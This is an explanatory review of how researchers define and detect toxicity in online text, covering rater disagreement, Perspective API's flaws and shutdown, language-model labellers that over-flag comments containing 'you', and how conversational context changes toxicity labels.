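# Defining toxicity in text by its measurable effects

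## How is toxicity in text usually defined and detected?

In research on online text, *toxicity* covers insulting, hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful communication. Toxicity detectors are programs that find such text. A newspaper might use one to hold back abusive comments, and a company might use one to keep abuse out of the text it uses to train a language model. Researchers build most detectors by having people label a sample of comments, then training a program to reproduce the labels.

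Readers disagree about whether even very simple messages are toxic. *Redefining Toxicity* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) gives the example of "I don't like you", which some people find toxic and others do not. It is hostile when said to a stranger, but it is also a plain statement of feeling with no insult in it, and between old friends it may be a joke. In the experiment behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. That count is generous because it includes disagreement over whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

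### From a definition to a score

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, documented the usual process unusually fully. Working at the Wikimedia Foundation and at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, they wanted to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. A personal attack is a narrower target than toxicity, but builders of toxicity detectors go through much the same steps:

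1. Researchers choose a definition of what they want to find.
2. They turn it into written instructions, usually a question with a few fixed answers. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.
3. Raters, people paid or asked to label texts, answer the question for a sample of comments. Here each rater first had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten raters labelled each of 115,737 comments.
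4. A majority vote reduces the answers to one label. If seven of ten raters see an attack, the comment becomes an attack.
5. The researchers train a classifier, a program whose settings they adjust until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. This one used only the comment's text, with no information about its author or the surrounding discussion.
6. For any new comment, the classifier produces a score between 0 and 1.
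7. Someone picks a threshold, and the software treats every comment above it as an attack.

Users of the finished detector never see the choices made at each step. Picking the question with the highest agreement makes labels more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. Even with that question, the raters' agreement was only 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

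Majority voting also discards how much the raters agreed, so a comment that six of ten raters call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten do. Wulczyn and colleagues tried training on the share of votes instead, so that seven out of ten became 0.7 rather than 1, and this improved even predictions of the majority label. It also changed the classifier's score from an estimate of how likely it is that most raters would call a comment an attack to an estimate of the fraction who would.

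The vote is cruder when there are fewer raters. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million online forum comments that raters had each marked "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". About 8% were labelled toxic. Yue and Vance (2026) analysed a large part of this collection in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. In that part, two thirds of the comments have exactly four raters, and a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. If four raters split two-two on "I don't like you", it would therefore count as toxic, but it would not if one of the two who called it toxic changed their mind.

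### A judgement of manner joined to a predicted effect

The definition of toxicity usually goes back to Jigsaw. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, defined toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" ones that are "likely to make you leave a discussion". They trained a classifier on 127,820 Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or non-toxic.

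That definition combines a judgement of a comment's manner with a prediction of its effect. Readers judge whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable by their own idea of good manners, but somebody could in principle check whether it is likely to make people leave by watching who does. A comment can also meet one criterion without meeting the other. An insult may be plainly rude and still keep everyone in the thread, eager to answer it. A courteous explanation of why women do not belong in the profession under discussion might drive readers out.

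The published definition seems to require that a comment be both rude and likely to make someone leave. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the rating scheme behind Jigsaw's detector let raters apply the label when a comment met only one of these conditions. The answer options that Yue and Vance reprint are closer to the published wording. Under these options, a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment is "toxic" if you are "somewhat likely" to leave because of it, and "very toxic" if you are "very likely" to. No option clearly fits a comment that a rater finds rude but that wouldn't make them leave, so raters presumably handled such comments in different ways.

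The wording of the definition has also changed. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) refers to "language" likely to make "someone" leave, where the earlier wording had "you". Raters can at least consult their own reactions when asked about "you", but "someone" requires them to guess about strangers, and in a large enough audience almost any remark is likely to make someone leave. Under either wording, raters only predict this from isolated comments, and nobody actually leaves a discussion.

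Many researchers, though not all, still rely on this definition in 2026. Yue and Vance put the four-option question to large language models, which increasingly do the labelling that crowd raters used to do. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on cleaning the text used to train language models, also describes toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable speech that may make the other party withdraw. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) instead labels some 20 million messages from the streaming platform Twitch using the platform's own categories: harassment, discrimination and slurs, sexual content, and profanity. Under these categories, a friendly swear word can count as toxic whether or not it would make anyone leave the conversation.

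### Four bases for defining hateful speech

Researchers also disagree about which word to use. According to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026), the literature frequently conflates "toxic", "offensive", "hate", "abusive" and similar terms, although severe but rational criticism can offend without being toxic. Scholars have sorted definitions more carefully in the debate over hate speech, a narrower category that concerns attacks on people as members of a group. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech*, Luvell Anderson and Michael Barnes adopt four bases for defining it from the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm it causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it uses, and its bearing on its targets' dignity.

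Susan Brison's definition is based mostly on harm. It covers speech that vilifies people for characteristics such as race or religion, if that speech is face to face, creates a hostile or intimidating environment, or amounts to group libel. Harm alone is too broad a criterion. Berezin and colleagues point out that a judge's verdict or bad news can hurt the person who hears it without being toxic.

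A definition by content instead judges the idea expressed, for example whether a statement expresses or incites hatred of a group. Its advantage is that it treats "Arabs out of France" and a politer sentence with the same message alike. But someone has to decide which contents qualify, and where hatred ends and heated political argument begins. Post suggests using the surrounding social norms to decide. Anderson and Barnes object that a minority with little influence over those norms then has little influence over the definition either.

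Definitions based on the words used are the easiest to turn into software, because a list of slurs is easy to search for. But they miss toxic sentences that contain no slur, such as "Women, back to the kitchen!", an example from Berezin and colleagues. They also wrongly flag members of a group who have reclaimed a slur and use it among themselves without hatred.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases his account of hate speech on dignity, arguing that such speech undermines its target's basic standing as a social equal. German criminal law similarly prohibits attacks on human dignity by insulting or maliciously defaming part of the population. Dignity-based definitions also risk being too broad, since a good deal of contentious political speech questions the standing of some group.

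Dixon and colleagues' definition partly fits more than one of these. It judges a comment's manner, which loosely resembles the definitions by words, and it predicts that people will leave the discussion, which is a mild kind of harm. Post's remarks contain a useful test for all such definitions, which is whether they achieve what their users want. A newspaper that wants to keep its readers talking and a court that wants to punish incitement may reasonably use different definitions.

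### What a thermometer has that a toxicity score lacks

Hartmann and colleagues examine Jigsaw's detector using social scientists' terms for the gap between a vague notion and a number. Temperature can illustrate these terms. Everyone has a rough notion of hot and cold, which physicists replaced with an explicitly defined quantity, temperature. Something explicitly defined that a measurement is meant to capture is called a *construct*. An *operational definition* is the procedure for getting a value, such as putting the thermometer in the water, waiting until the column of liquid stops moving, and reading the scale. The height of the column is a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for a quantity that is hard to observe. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the readings capture temperature and not something else.

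Two thermometers hanging in direct sunlight will give almost identical readings, both higher than the air temperature. Comparing them with each other won't reveal the error. Finding it requires a theory of what heats the glass, or a thermometer in the shade.

The construct of toxicity is roughly what Dixon and colleagues' sentence describes. The operational definition is to show the comment to several raters, ask the four-option question and count the votes. Those votes are a proxy for the construct, and the classifier's score is a proxy for the votes. When researchers report that a detector agrees well with human labels, they have compared the score with the votes. Hartmann and colleagues note of Jigsaw's detector that when a benchmark's labels come from the same rating scheme as the training data, agreement shows that the detector follows the scheme but does not support the construct behind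 it.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Agreement with labels is still worth measuring, and four measures of it are common in this literature. Suppose raters call 10 of 100 comments toxic, and a detector flags 12 comments, including 6 of the raters' 10.

*Precision* is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 6 of 12, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of toxic comments that the detector flags, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values. A detector that flagged all 100 comments would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be only 0.18.

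*Kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The detector and the raters agree on 90% of the comments (6 toxic and 84 not), but a detector that never flagged anything would also agree with the raters on 90%. If the detector flagged 12% of comments at random, it would agree with the raters on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 of them, or 80.4%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49, for this detector and 0 for the one that never flags anything.

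Human readers differ considerably in what they call toxic. Yue and Vance drew one rater at random for each comment and compared that rater with the majority of the others. Kappa was 0.43 and recall 0.595, so a single reader misses about four in ten of the comments that most of the others call toxic. Fuchs and colleagues report an F1 of 94.5% for their language model on a public collection of 5,000 messages. On 100 messages from Twitch, however, agreement was only moderate, both between the model and human raters (average kappa 0.53) and among the raters themselves (0.55). With three raters and 100 messages, the small difference between those two values means little.

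All of these numbers except the human ones also depend on the threshold. Detoxify is a free detector trained on Jigsaw's data. In Yue and Vance's comparison, it finds 35% of the toxic news comments at a threshold of 0.6, and its precision, calculated from their figures, is about 70%. If the threshold is lowered until Detoxify flags twice as many comments, it finds 54% of the toxic ones, and its precision falls to 54%. A moderator who wants to avoid deleting innocent comments would prefer the higher threshold, but one who sends every flagged comment to a human reviewer might well prefer the lower one.

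### Where the scores go

The best-known detector is Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 as a free service and will close on 31 December 2026. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Its original use is moderation, where the software blocks a comment or moves it up a queue for human review.

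Hartmann and colleagues grouped 223 papers by how they used Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline to compare other detectors against. Another 50 used it to measure online discussion, so their findings about how people behave depend on the accuracy of its scores. In 29, developers used it to filter training data by scoring a huge body of text and removing whatever it flagged before training a language model on the rest. The remaining 61 used it to evaluate text written by language models.

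Shao and colleagues' experiment is an example of such an evaluation. They had a language model continue each prompt in a test set 25 times and measured how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. After they trained the older model GPT2-XL on text cleaned by their method, this probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18. That is a large drop in Detoxify scores, but it is harder to tell how much toxicity itself fell, because the cleaning method had used the same detector to choose among candidate rewrites.

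None of these uses requires anyone to observe what a message did to its readers. Toxicity is usually defined by an effect, but the usual pipeline collects raters' guesses about that effect, mixed with their sense of what is rude. In *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) objected that the usual approach provides no quantitative measure and rests on highly subjective cultural terms. They proposed to define toxicity by the stress that a message causes when it breaks accepted norms. Researchers can at least try to measure stress, but a judge's verdict causes stress too. It is therefore an open question whether a measured effect can replace judgements about a message's manner, or whether the definition still needs some such judgement to tell an insult from a verdict.

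## How well do existing labels and tools measure toxicity?

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi object that the usual definition of toxicity is too vague. If they are right, raters who use it should produce poor labels, and many labels in this field are poor. But bad data can also come from a tool that changes without notice or from a biased model, and a new definition would not fix either problem.

### Datasets that use the same words differently

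*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared six public English datasets and found that their categories were mostly incompatible. Definitions of "hate speech", for example, differ widely. Waseem and Hovy's tweet dataset uses a checklist of eleven criteria, including using a racial slur and supporting a hashtag such as #BanIslam. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members, and they deliberately exclude some uses of offensive terms. A tweet that jokingly uses a racial slur for the writer's own group is therefore hate speech under the checklist, but probably not under Davidson and colleagues' definition.

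Fortuna and colleagues prefer the checklist because it is more explicit, but only the checklist misclassifies the joke.

Labels can contradict each other within a dataset too. Jigsaw's collection of 159,571 Wikipedia comments includes insults and threats as kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 insults and 22 threats that were not labeled "toxic". These are a small share of the roughly 16,000 comments with any negative label.

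They also compared the texts behind the labels. They turned each message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar words, and averaged the vectors for each label. The averages for "toxic" and "aggression", both umbrella terms, were not close together. Tweets labelled sexist in one dataset were closer on average to Wikipedia comments labelled toxic than to tweets labelled misogynous in another. Different definitions only partly explain these results. One team had searched Facebook for phrases such as "she is" and "antifa", while Jigsaw took its comments from Wikipedia, so the texts would have differed even under a shared definition.

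Racism in Waseem and Hovy's tweets was the most uniform category, which Fortuna and colleagues took as a sign that it was well defined. *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020) points out that all the tweets labelled racist in that dataset came from nine users. The texts may be similar mostly because so few people wrote them. The dataset also has an unusually high rater agreement of 0.84, but Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves and then had a third party check the labels.

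Other teams got much lower agreement. One of the 17 datasets that Madukwe and colleagues reviewed, a set of Italian Facebook comments, has a kappa of 0.19. In a collection of 80,000 English tweets, copies of the same tweet sometimes have opposite labels, and a detector cannot learn anything useful from such pairs.

Later studies made the problem worse by merging labels in different ways. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, 5.8% of tweets are labelled hate speech, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither. Some studies merged hate speech with offensive, so 83% of the tweets became positive examples. Another merged offensive with neither, which left under 6% as positive examples. Detectors trained on the same tweets therefore learned to flag very different things, although all were called hate speech detectors.

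Some datasets also lose tweets over time, whatever definition of toxicity was used. Several teams published only the ID numbers of the tweets in their datasets, which disappear when users delete them or Twitter removes them. In June 2020, Madukwe and colleagues could retrieve only 18,943 of the 80,000 tweets just mentioned.

Labels continue to vary between datasets. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) contrasts a dataset that has four yes-or-no labels with one that has 53, plus 11 numerical ratings. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), some researchers still borrow a definition of hate speech and others write their own. A newspaper and a court need different definitions, but researchers make a mistake when they pool or compare datasets as if the labels meant the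 same thing.

### Perspective API

For years most researchers avoided choosing among these datasets by using Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, and some of the faults they describe come from how Jigsaw worded its definition of toxicity. Raters could call a comment toxic when it met only one half of the definition, so we can't tell from a high score whether they found the comment rude or expected it to drive people away. Perspective's other scores are no better defined. The definition of "severe toxicity", for example, differs from that of toxicity mainly by the word "very".

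A loose definition also makes it easy to use a tool for something it doesn't measure. On congressional tweets, Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of political incivility, whatever the threshold. This could mean that two thirds of the flagged tweets were civil and that the tool missed two thirds of the uncivil ones. Incivility is a different construct from toxicity, so the result is mostly evidence against using one as a stand-in for the other. Fortuna and colleagues report that in a 2019 competition on offensive language, Perspective reached an F1 of 0.79 and came 12th of 103 entries without any training on the competition's data. The two values are not strictly comparable, because F1 also depends on how common the positive cases are, but they suggest that Perspective was much better at detecting offensive language than political incivility.

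Many other faults would have remained under any definition. For example, a score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance that a comment is toxic, but Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half of the comments were toxic. If the score is exactly right on that set, comments scoring 0.9 include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. A forum where only 10% of comments are toxic has nine times as many harmless comments for each toxic one, so a comment scoring 0.9 there has only a 50% chance of being toxic.

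In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective about content that it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. The base rate may explain this, but the participants may also have had different standards from Jigsaw's raters.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers or a full record of the changes. RealToxicityPrompts is a widely used set of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored these openings with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Jigsaw had good reason to update the model, because slurs and coded language change, but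 a researcher comparing scores from different years could easily have mistaken an update for a change in how people talk.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often and missed much of the hate directed at marginalised groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

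It is hard to say how much the definition contributes to these disparities. A rater who doesn't know a dialect may find it rude, and raters' backgrounds and beliefs do affect their labels. The Hindi example seems to have more to do with a lack of suitable training data. Outsiders can't settle the question because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were or where all the comments came from. Hartmann and colleagues therefore say the disparities can be measured but not explained.

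Perspective's errors could also go unnoticed when developers used it both to filter training data and to test the resulting model. Suppose Perspective gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in African-American English. Filtering removes those sentences, so the model learns less of the dialect. When the developer then tests the model with Perspective, it gets a better toxicity score than a model that writes in the dialect often, so the original error looks like an improvement in safety. Any detector used for both purposes could cause this problem, even one trained on a perfectly clear definition.

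Jigsaw published Perspective's model descriptions, training data and tests of its biases, so critics had far more to examine than they have for most commercial tools. This long list of faults therefore does not show that Perspective was worse than its competitors. It also detected hate speech in real-world data better than academic models did, although it still performed badly.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure of Perspective to progress in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After 31 December, nobody will be able to score a new text with Perspective or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others will still be able to compare new detectors with it.

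None of the examined replacements for Perspective avoids its problems. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. "Guard" models apply a written policy supplied by the user, so the definition depends on whoever writes that policy.

### Language models and the word "you"

Many researchers will use large language models to label toxicity instead. In October 2026 Yue and Vance published a large test of this approach. They took 1.25 million comments from news sites, in about 271,000 reply threads, for which crowd raters had already answered Jigsaw's four-option question. They put the same question to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for every comment. The model labelled 22% of the comments toxic, compared with 7.6% by the raters' votes.

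Haiku's extra flags fell disproportionately on comments that addressed someone. The table gives false-positive rates, the share of non-toxic comments (as determined by the raters' votes) that a labeller flags. "Second-person words" are "you", "your" and related forms.

| Labeller | No second-person word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
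| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Sonnet, another Claude model, labelled only a 5% sample of the articles' threads. Yue and Vance set Detoxify's threshold so that it flags as many comments as the raters did. They compared the single rater with the majority of the other raters.

Haiku called comments toxic more often when they contained more "you"s, even among comments of similar length. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, the rate rose from 8.3% to 42.9%. Yue and Vance then changed only the pronouns. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly non-toxic comments at least two replies deep in a thread, replacing "you" with "they" lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. In similar comments that contained "they" and no "you",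 replacing "they" with "you" raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

Some of these supposed false positives look like insults. No rater labeled "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but Haiku did, and many readers would agree with that label. It also seems reasonable to treat an insult addressed to someone as worse than the same insult about a third person, but that doesn't justify flagging a recommendation to read an article.

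The bias matters most when researchers study how conversations develop. Replies tend to address the person they answer. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. An error that depends on the word "you" therefore also depends on a comment's depth in the thread. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's, so someone who had only Haiku's labels would conclude that discussions become more toxic as they go on.

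Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of this false rise in the 5% sample. The rise disappeared when Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words. But showing Haiku the comment being answered made the false rise larger.

All seven language models in the study too often flagged comments containing words like "you". Even when each model was set to flag as many comments as the raters did, false positives were between 3.3 and 5.1 times as common among comments with at least four such words as among comments with none. The effect on the trend with depth varied more across models. At the same setting, it was largest for the two Claude models, smaller for four open models, and indistinguishable from zero for Google's Gemma 3. Detoxify, which stood in for Perspective, showed no false rise with depth, so this bias gives little reason to distrust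 earlier findings about escalation that relied on Perspective.

### Why a high kappa does not rule this out

Researchers usually check a labeller by measuring its agreement with a few hundred human labels. Yue and Vance give an example of what such a check can miss. Suppose there are equally many comments at each depth from 0 to 6, and 10% of the comments at each depth are toxic. A labeller finds 80% of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level, up to 11% at depth 6.

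For comparison, a hypothetical second labeller also finds 80% of the toxic comments but wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones at every depth.

| Reply depth | Toxic | First labeller flags | Second labeller flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 10% | 17.9% | 15.2% |

The first labeller reports that toxicity rises by 0.9 points per level, and the second correctly reports no trend. Both make the same number of each kind of mistake, so both have a kappa of 0.58. A third labeller with the first one's error rates in reverse order would report that toxicity falls, with the same kappa.

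The general result splits the trend that a labeller reports into three parts:

reported trend = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true trend + the part due to false positives that vary with depth + the part due to true positives that vary with depth

In the example, the true trend is zero, so the first part is (0.80 − 0.08) × 0 = 0. The second part is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because 90% of comments are harmless and the false positive rate among them rises by one point per level. The last part is zero because the labeller finds the same share of toxic comments at every depth. If error rates don't vary with depth, only the first part remains. The reported trend is then weaker than the true one, but in the same direction as long as the labeller flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones.

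Kappa depends only on how many mistakes of each kind there are. It cannot guarantee a correct trend, because moving the same number of mistakes to different comments can change the trend without changing kappa. The trend is largest when the flags are on the deepest comments and smallest when they are on the shallowest. For the news comments, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flags the same number of comments as the raters did could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Every language model in this study had a kappa far below 0.9.

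These are worst cases, and real labellers' mistakes do not fall in such damaging patterns. In six of the seven sets of conversations that Yue and Vance examined, a higher kappa usually went with a smaller error in the trend. Every language model also agreed with the raters less well than a single rater did (kappa 0.10 to 0.33, against 0.43), so a routine agreement check would have given a researcher some reason to worry. But the check would not have helped much in choosing a model, because of the seven models at the raters' flag rate, Sonnet agreed with the raters best and distorted the trend most.

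### Correcting a model with human votes

Researchers could detect the bias because they had human labels to compare with the models' outputs. Raters produced those labels by answering the question that critics call vague. Individual raters answered it inconsistently, but their combined labels revealed an error that the models shared.

Pooling more raters' votes reveals a stronger link between toxic comments and toxic replies. Yue and Vance also found that, when all of a comment's raters are counted, a reply is 2.39 times as likely to be toxic if the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio is 2.10 with the majority vote of three raters and 1.63 with only one, because individual raters' inconsistency weakens the measured link.

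A common way to correct for a labeller's mistakes is to estimate its error rates and divide the reported trend by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This undoes the weakening in the first part of the formula, but it also enlarges the other two parts. The correction would raise Haiku's false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

Yue and Vance propose a different method, Threadsafe, which uses the language model to decide where human labels are most needed. It first collects a small batch of human labels and fits a statistical model that predicts the raters' verdict on every comment. It then randomly samples more comments for human raters, giving a higher probability to those that strongly affect the trend and whose labels are hard to predict. It refits the model after each batch.

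The final estimate adds up the predictions for all comments and corrects the total with the errors found in the sample. Suppose a comment had a 2% chance of selection, the model predicted 0.3, and the raters called it toxic, which counts as 1. The prediction was 0.7 too low, and the method counts this error 50 times because only about 1 in 50 such comments is sampled. Averaged over all possible samples, the sum of these weighted errors equals the total error of the predictions. The estimate of the trend is therefore unbiased however inaccurate the language model is, though a worse model makes it less precise.

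In simulations on the news comments, the typical margin of error was 1.34 points per level with 250 human labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93 when the raters' trend is −0.12. Even 8,000 are too few to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend.

Threadsafe corrects a model's results to match the raters' votes. If most raters share a prejudice or overlook a kind of insult, the corrected results will contain the same mistake.

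### Rewording the question

Yue and Vance also changed Haiku's instructions to help separate the effect of the wording from the model's own bias. Jigsaw's definition contains the word "you" because it is based on whether a comment would make you leave a discussion. Restating the definition in the third person, with a note that one reader had written the comment to another, left the false rise about the same. The rise was larger when they told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and also when they let the model reason at length before answering.

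Having Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition, and flag as many as the raters did, helped more and left only a third of the false rise. Most of the improvement came from the new rating rather than the number of flags, but the definition and the scale changed together, so this experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

More specific questions also reduced the bias without removing it. On four other collections, from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, Haiku answered both the general toxicity question and the question that the collection's own raters had answered, such as whether a comment is a personal attack. Among comments that the raters had cleared, Haiku flagged those containing "you" 11 to 28 percentage points more often than the rest when asked about toxicity. The gap was 3 to 8 points when it was asked the specific questions. Part of that drop may be because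 Haiku flagged far fewer comments when asked the specific questions.

Better wording may not help human raters either. In an experiment described by Madukwe and colleagues, Ross and colleagues compared hate speech ratings of German tweets about refugees made with and without a definition. Agreement was only 0.18 to 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, and they concluded that hate speech needs a stronger definition. This supports the complaint about vagueness, but it also shows that giving raters a definition is not enough to make them agree.

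Defining toxicity by stress would therefore take more than rewording the question put to raters. Software that predicts stress from text could also learn to react to "you", and Jigsaw could still have retrained it without announcing it. To find such errors, researchers would need trustworthy stress measurements for at least a sample of messages. Threadsafe could in principle use measured stress instead of votes, because its arithmetic doesn't require the human data to be opinions. But someone would have to measure the stress caused by perhaps a thousand comments, which is much harder than asking a few raters about each.

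## How much does context change what readers call toxic?

"Keep the hell out" sounds hostile on its own but is harmless as an answer to someone asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives this example. The crowd raters who labeled Yue and Vance's news comments judged each one without seeing the comment it answered, as raters for most such collections have done. If the conversation often changes readers' judgments, then hiring more raters or writing clearer instructions won't fix labels given to isolated comments.

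### Three experiments with and without the conversation

For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the parent comment, to which this one replied. Three workers from each group judged every comment. The group without context labelled 11 comments toxic, and the group with context labelled 16. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it. "Great argument!", for instance, is hard to judge without the parent comment, whose writer called another editor "inherently stupid".

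A nine-to-four split is weak evidence of a direction, because a fair coin lands heads nine or more times in 13 tosses about 13% of the time. Some labels would also have differed even if both groups had seen the same thing, since three raters often disagree. The rise reappeared in a larger sample, where raters without context called 59 of 10,000 comments toxic and raters with context called 151 of another 10,000 toxic. But without context the toxic share was 4.4% in the small sample and 0.6% in the large one, although both were random samples of the same kind of comment. The choice of raters seems to have affected the toxic share more than whether they saw the parent comment.

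On Twitter, context had the opposite effect, and readers called fewer tweets abusive when they saw the thread. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli took 8,018 tweets that had at least one earlier tweet in their thread. Three crowd workers judged each tweet after reading the earlier ones, and about three months later workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. Workers called 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive when they read them alone and 800 (10%) when they read them in the thread, so at least 672 tweets (8.4%) changed label.

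Much of the difference concerns swearing. The reply "I'm fucking hanging up now" played along with a joke about phone calls, but read alone it looks like an angry end to a call. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive was 0.77 for tweets read alone and 0.39 for tweets read in their thread.

Menini and colleagues also observed that raters called fewer tweets abusive when the thread was longer:

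| Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive when read alone | Abusive when read in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 11.6% |
| 2 to 5 | 18.1% | 9.7% |
| 6 or more | 14.1% | 6.2% |

However, a smaller share of tweets from long threads looked abusive even alone, and context lowered the share by about eight points in every row. As a fraction of the tweets that looked abusive alone, the drop grows from 42% to 56% as threads get longer, so a longer thread may still have a somewhat larger effect. The sample may also exaggerate the effect of context. Only 38% of the abusive tweets in the original collection were still online with their text, compared with 55% of the others. If users and Twitter had mostly removed the worst abusive tweets, joking abuse would be unusually common among those that remained.

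Xenos and colleagues used 10,000 news comments released by Borkan and colleagues. They kept the existing labels from raters who had seen each comment alone, and paid five new raters per comment to judge it alongside the comment it replied to. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. Many of these changes are tiny. A change from one toxic vote in four to one in five, for example, counts as a fall. When Xenos and colleagues turned the votes into yes-or-no verdicts, the verdict stayed the same for 94.7% of comments.

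The new raters also called far fewer of these comments toxic, 1.2% compared with the original raters' 7.2%, by Yue and Vance's count. That drop requires slightly more changed verdicts than Xenos and colleagues counted, presumably because the two counts treated tied votes differently. Seeing the parent comment may explain part of the drop, but the new raters were also different people, whom the team had selected for high accuracy. Menini and colleagues avoided this problem by using one pool of workers for both conditions, so their comparison is the most convincing of the three.

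The results probably differ because the samples contained different kinds of comments. Friendly swearing is common on Twitter and looks abusive out of context, so reading the thread mostly makes tweets seem less toxic. Few comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages look toxic alone, so there are more polite-looking comments that could turn out to be sarcastic in context.

### Why the effect looks small on random comments

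Context can change only 5% of verdicts overall and still change most verdicts on ambiguous comments, because most comments are unambiguous. Hardly any parent comment would make "Thanks, I've fixed the link" toxic, for example. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments are ambiguous, and seeing the parent comment changes the verdict on 30 of those (60%) and on 19 of the other 950 (2%). A researcher who samples the forum at random will find that context changes 4.9% of verdicts, while one who studies only the ambiguous comments will find 60%.

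Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a comment's toxicity score would change with context, and used it to pick 250 comments from a collection of about two million. Clearly more of these were context-sensitive than in a random set of 250, and raters more often said that the parent comment had helped them. Even in the chosen set, context changed very few comments from toxic for nearly every rater to toxic for almost none.

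Moderators mainly look at comments that seem toxic, and context matters much more among those than across all comments. In the small Wikipedia sample, four of the 11 comments that looked toxic alone lost the label when raters saw the parent comment. On Twitter, at least 672 of 1,472 lost it, or 46%. Eleven comments are very few, but together these results suggest that a moderator who judges comments in isolation could be wrong about a third or more of those that seem to deserve removal.

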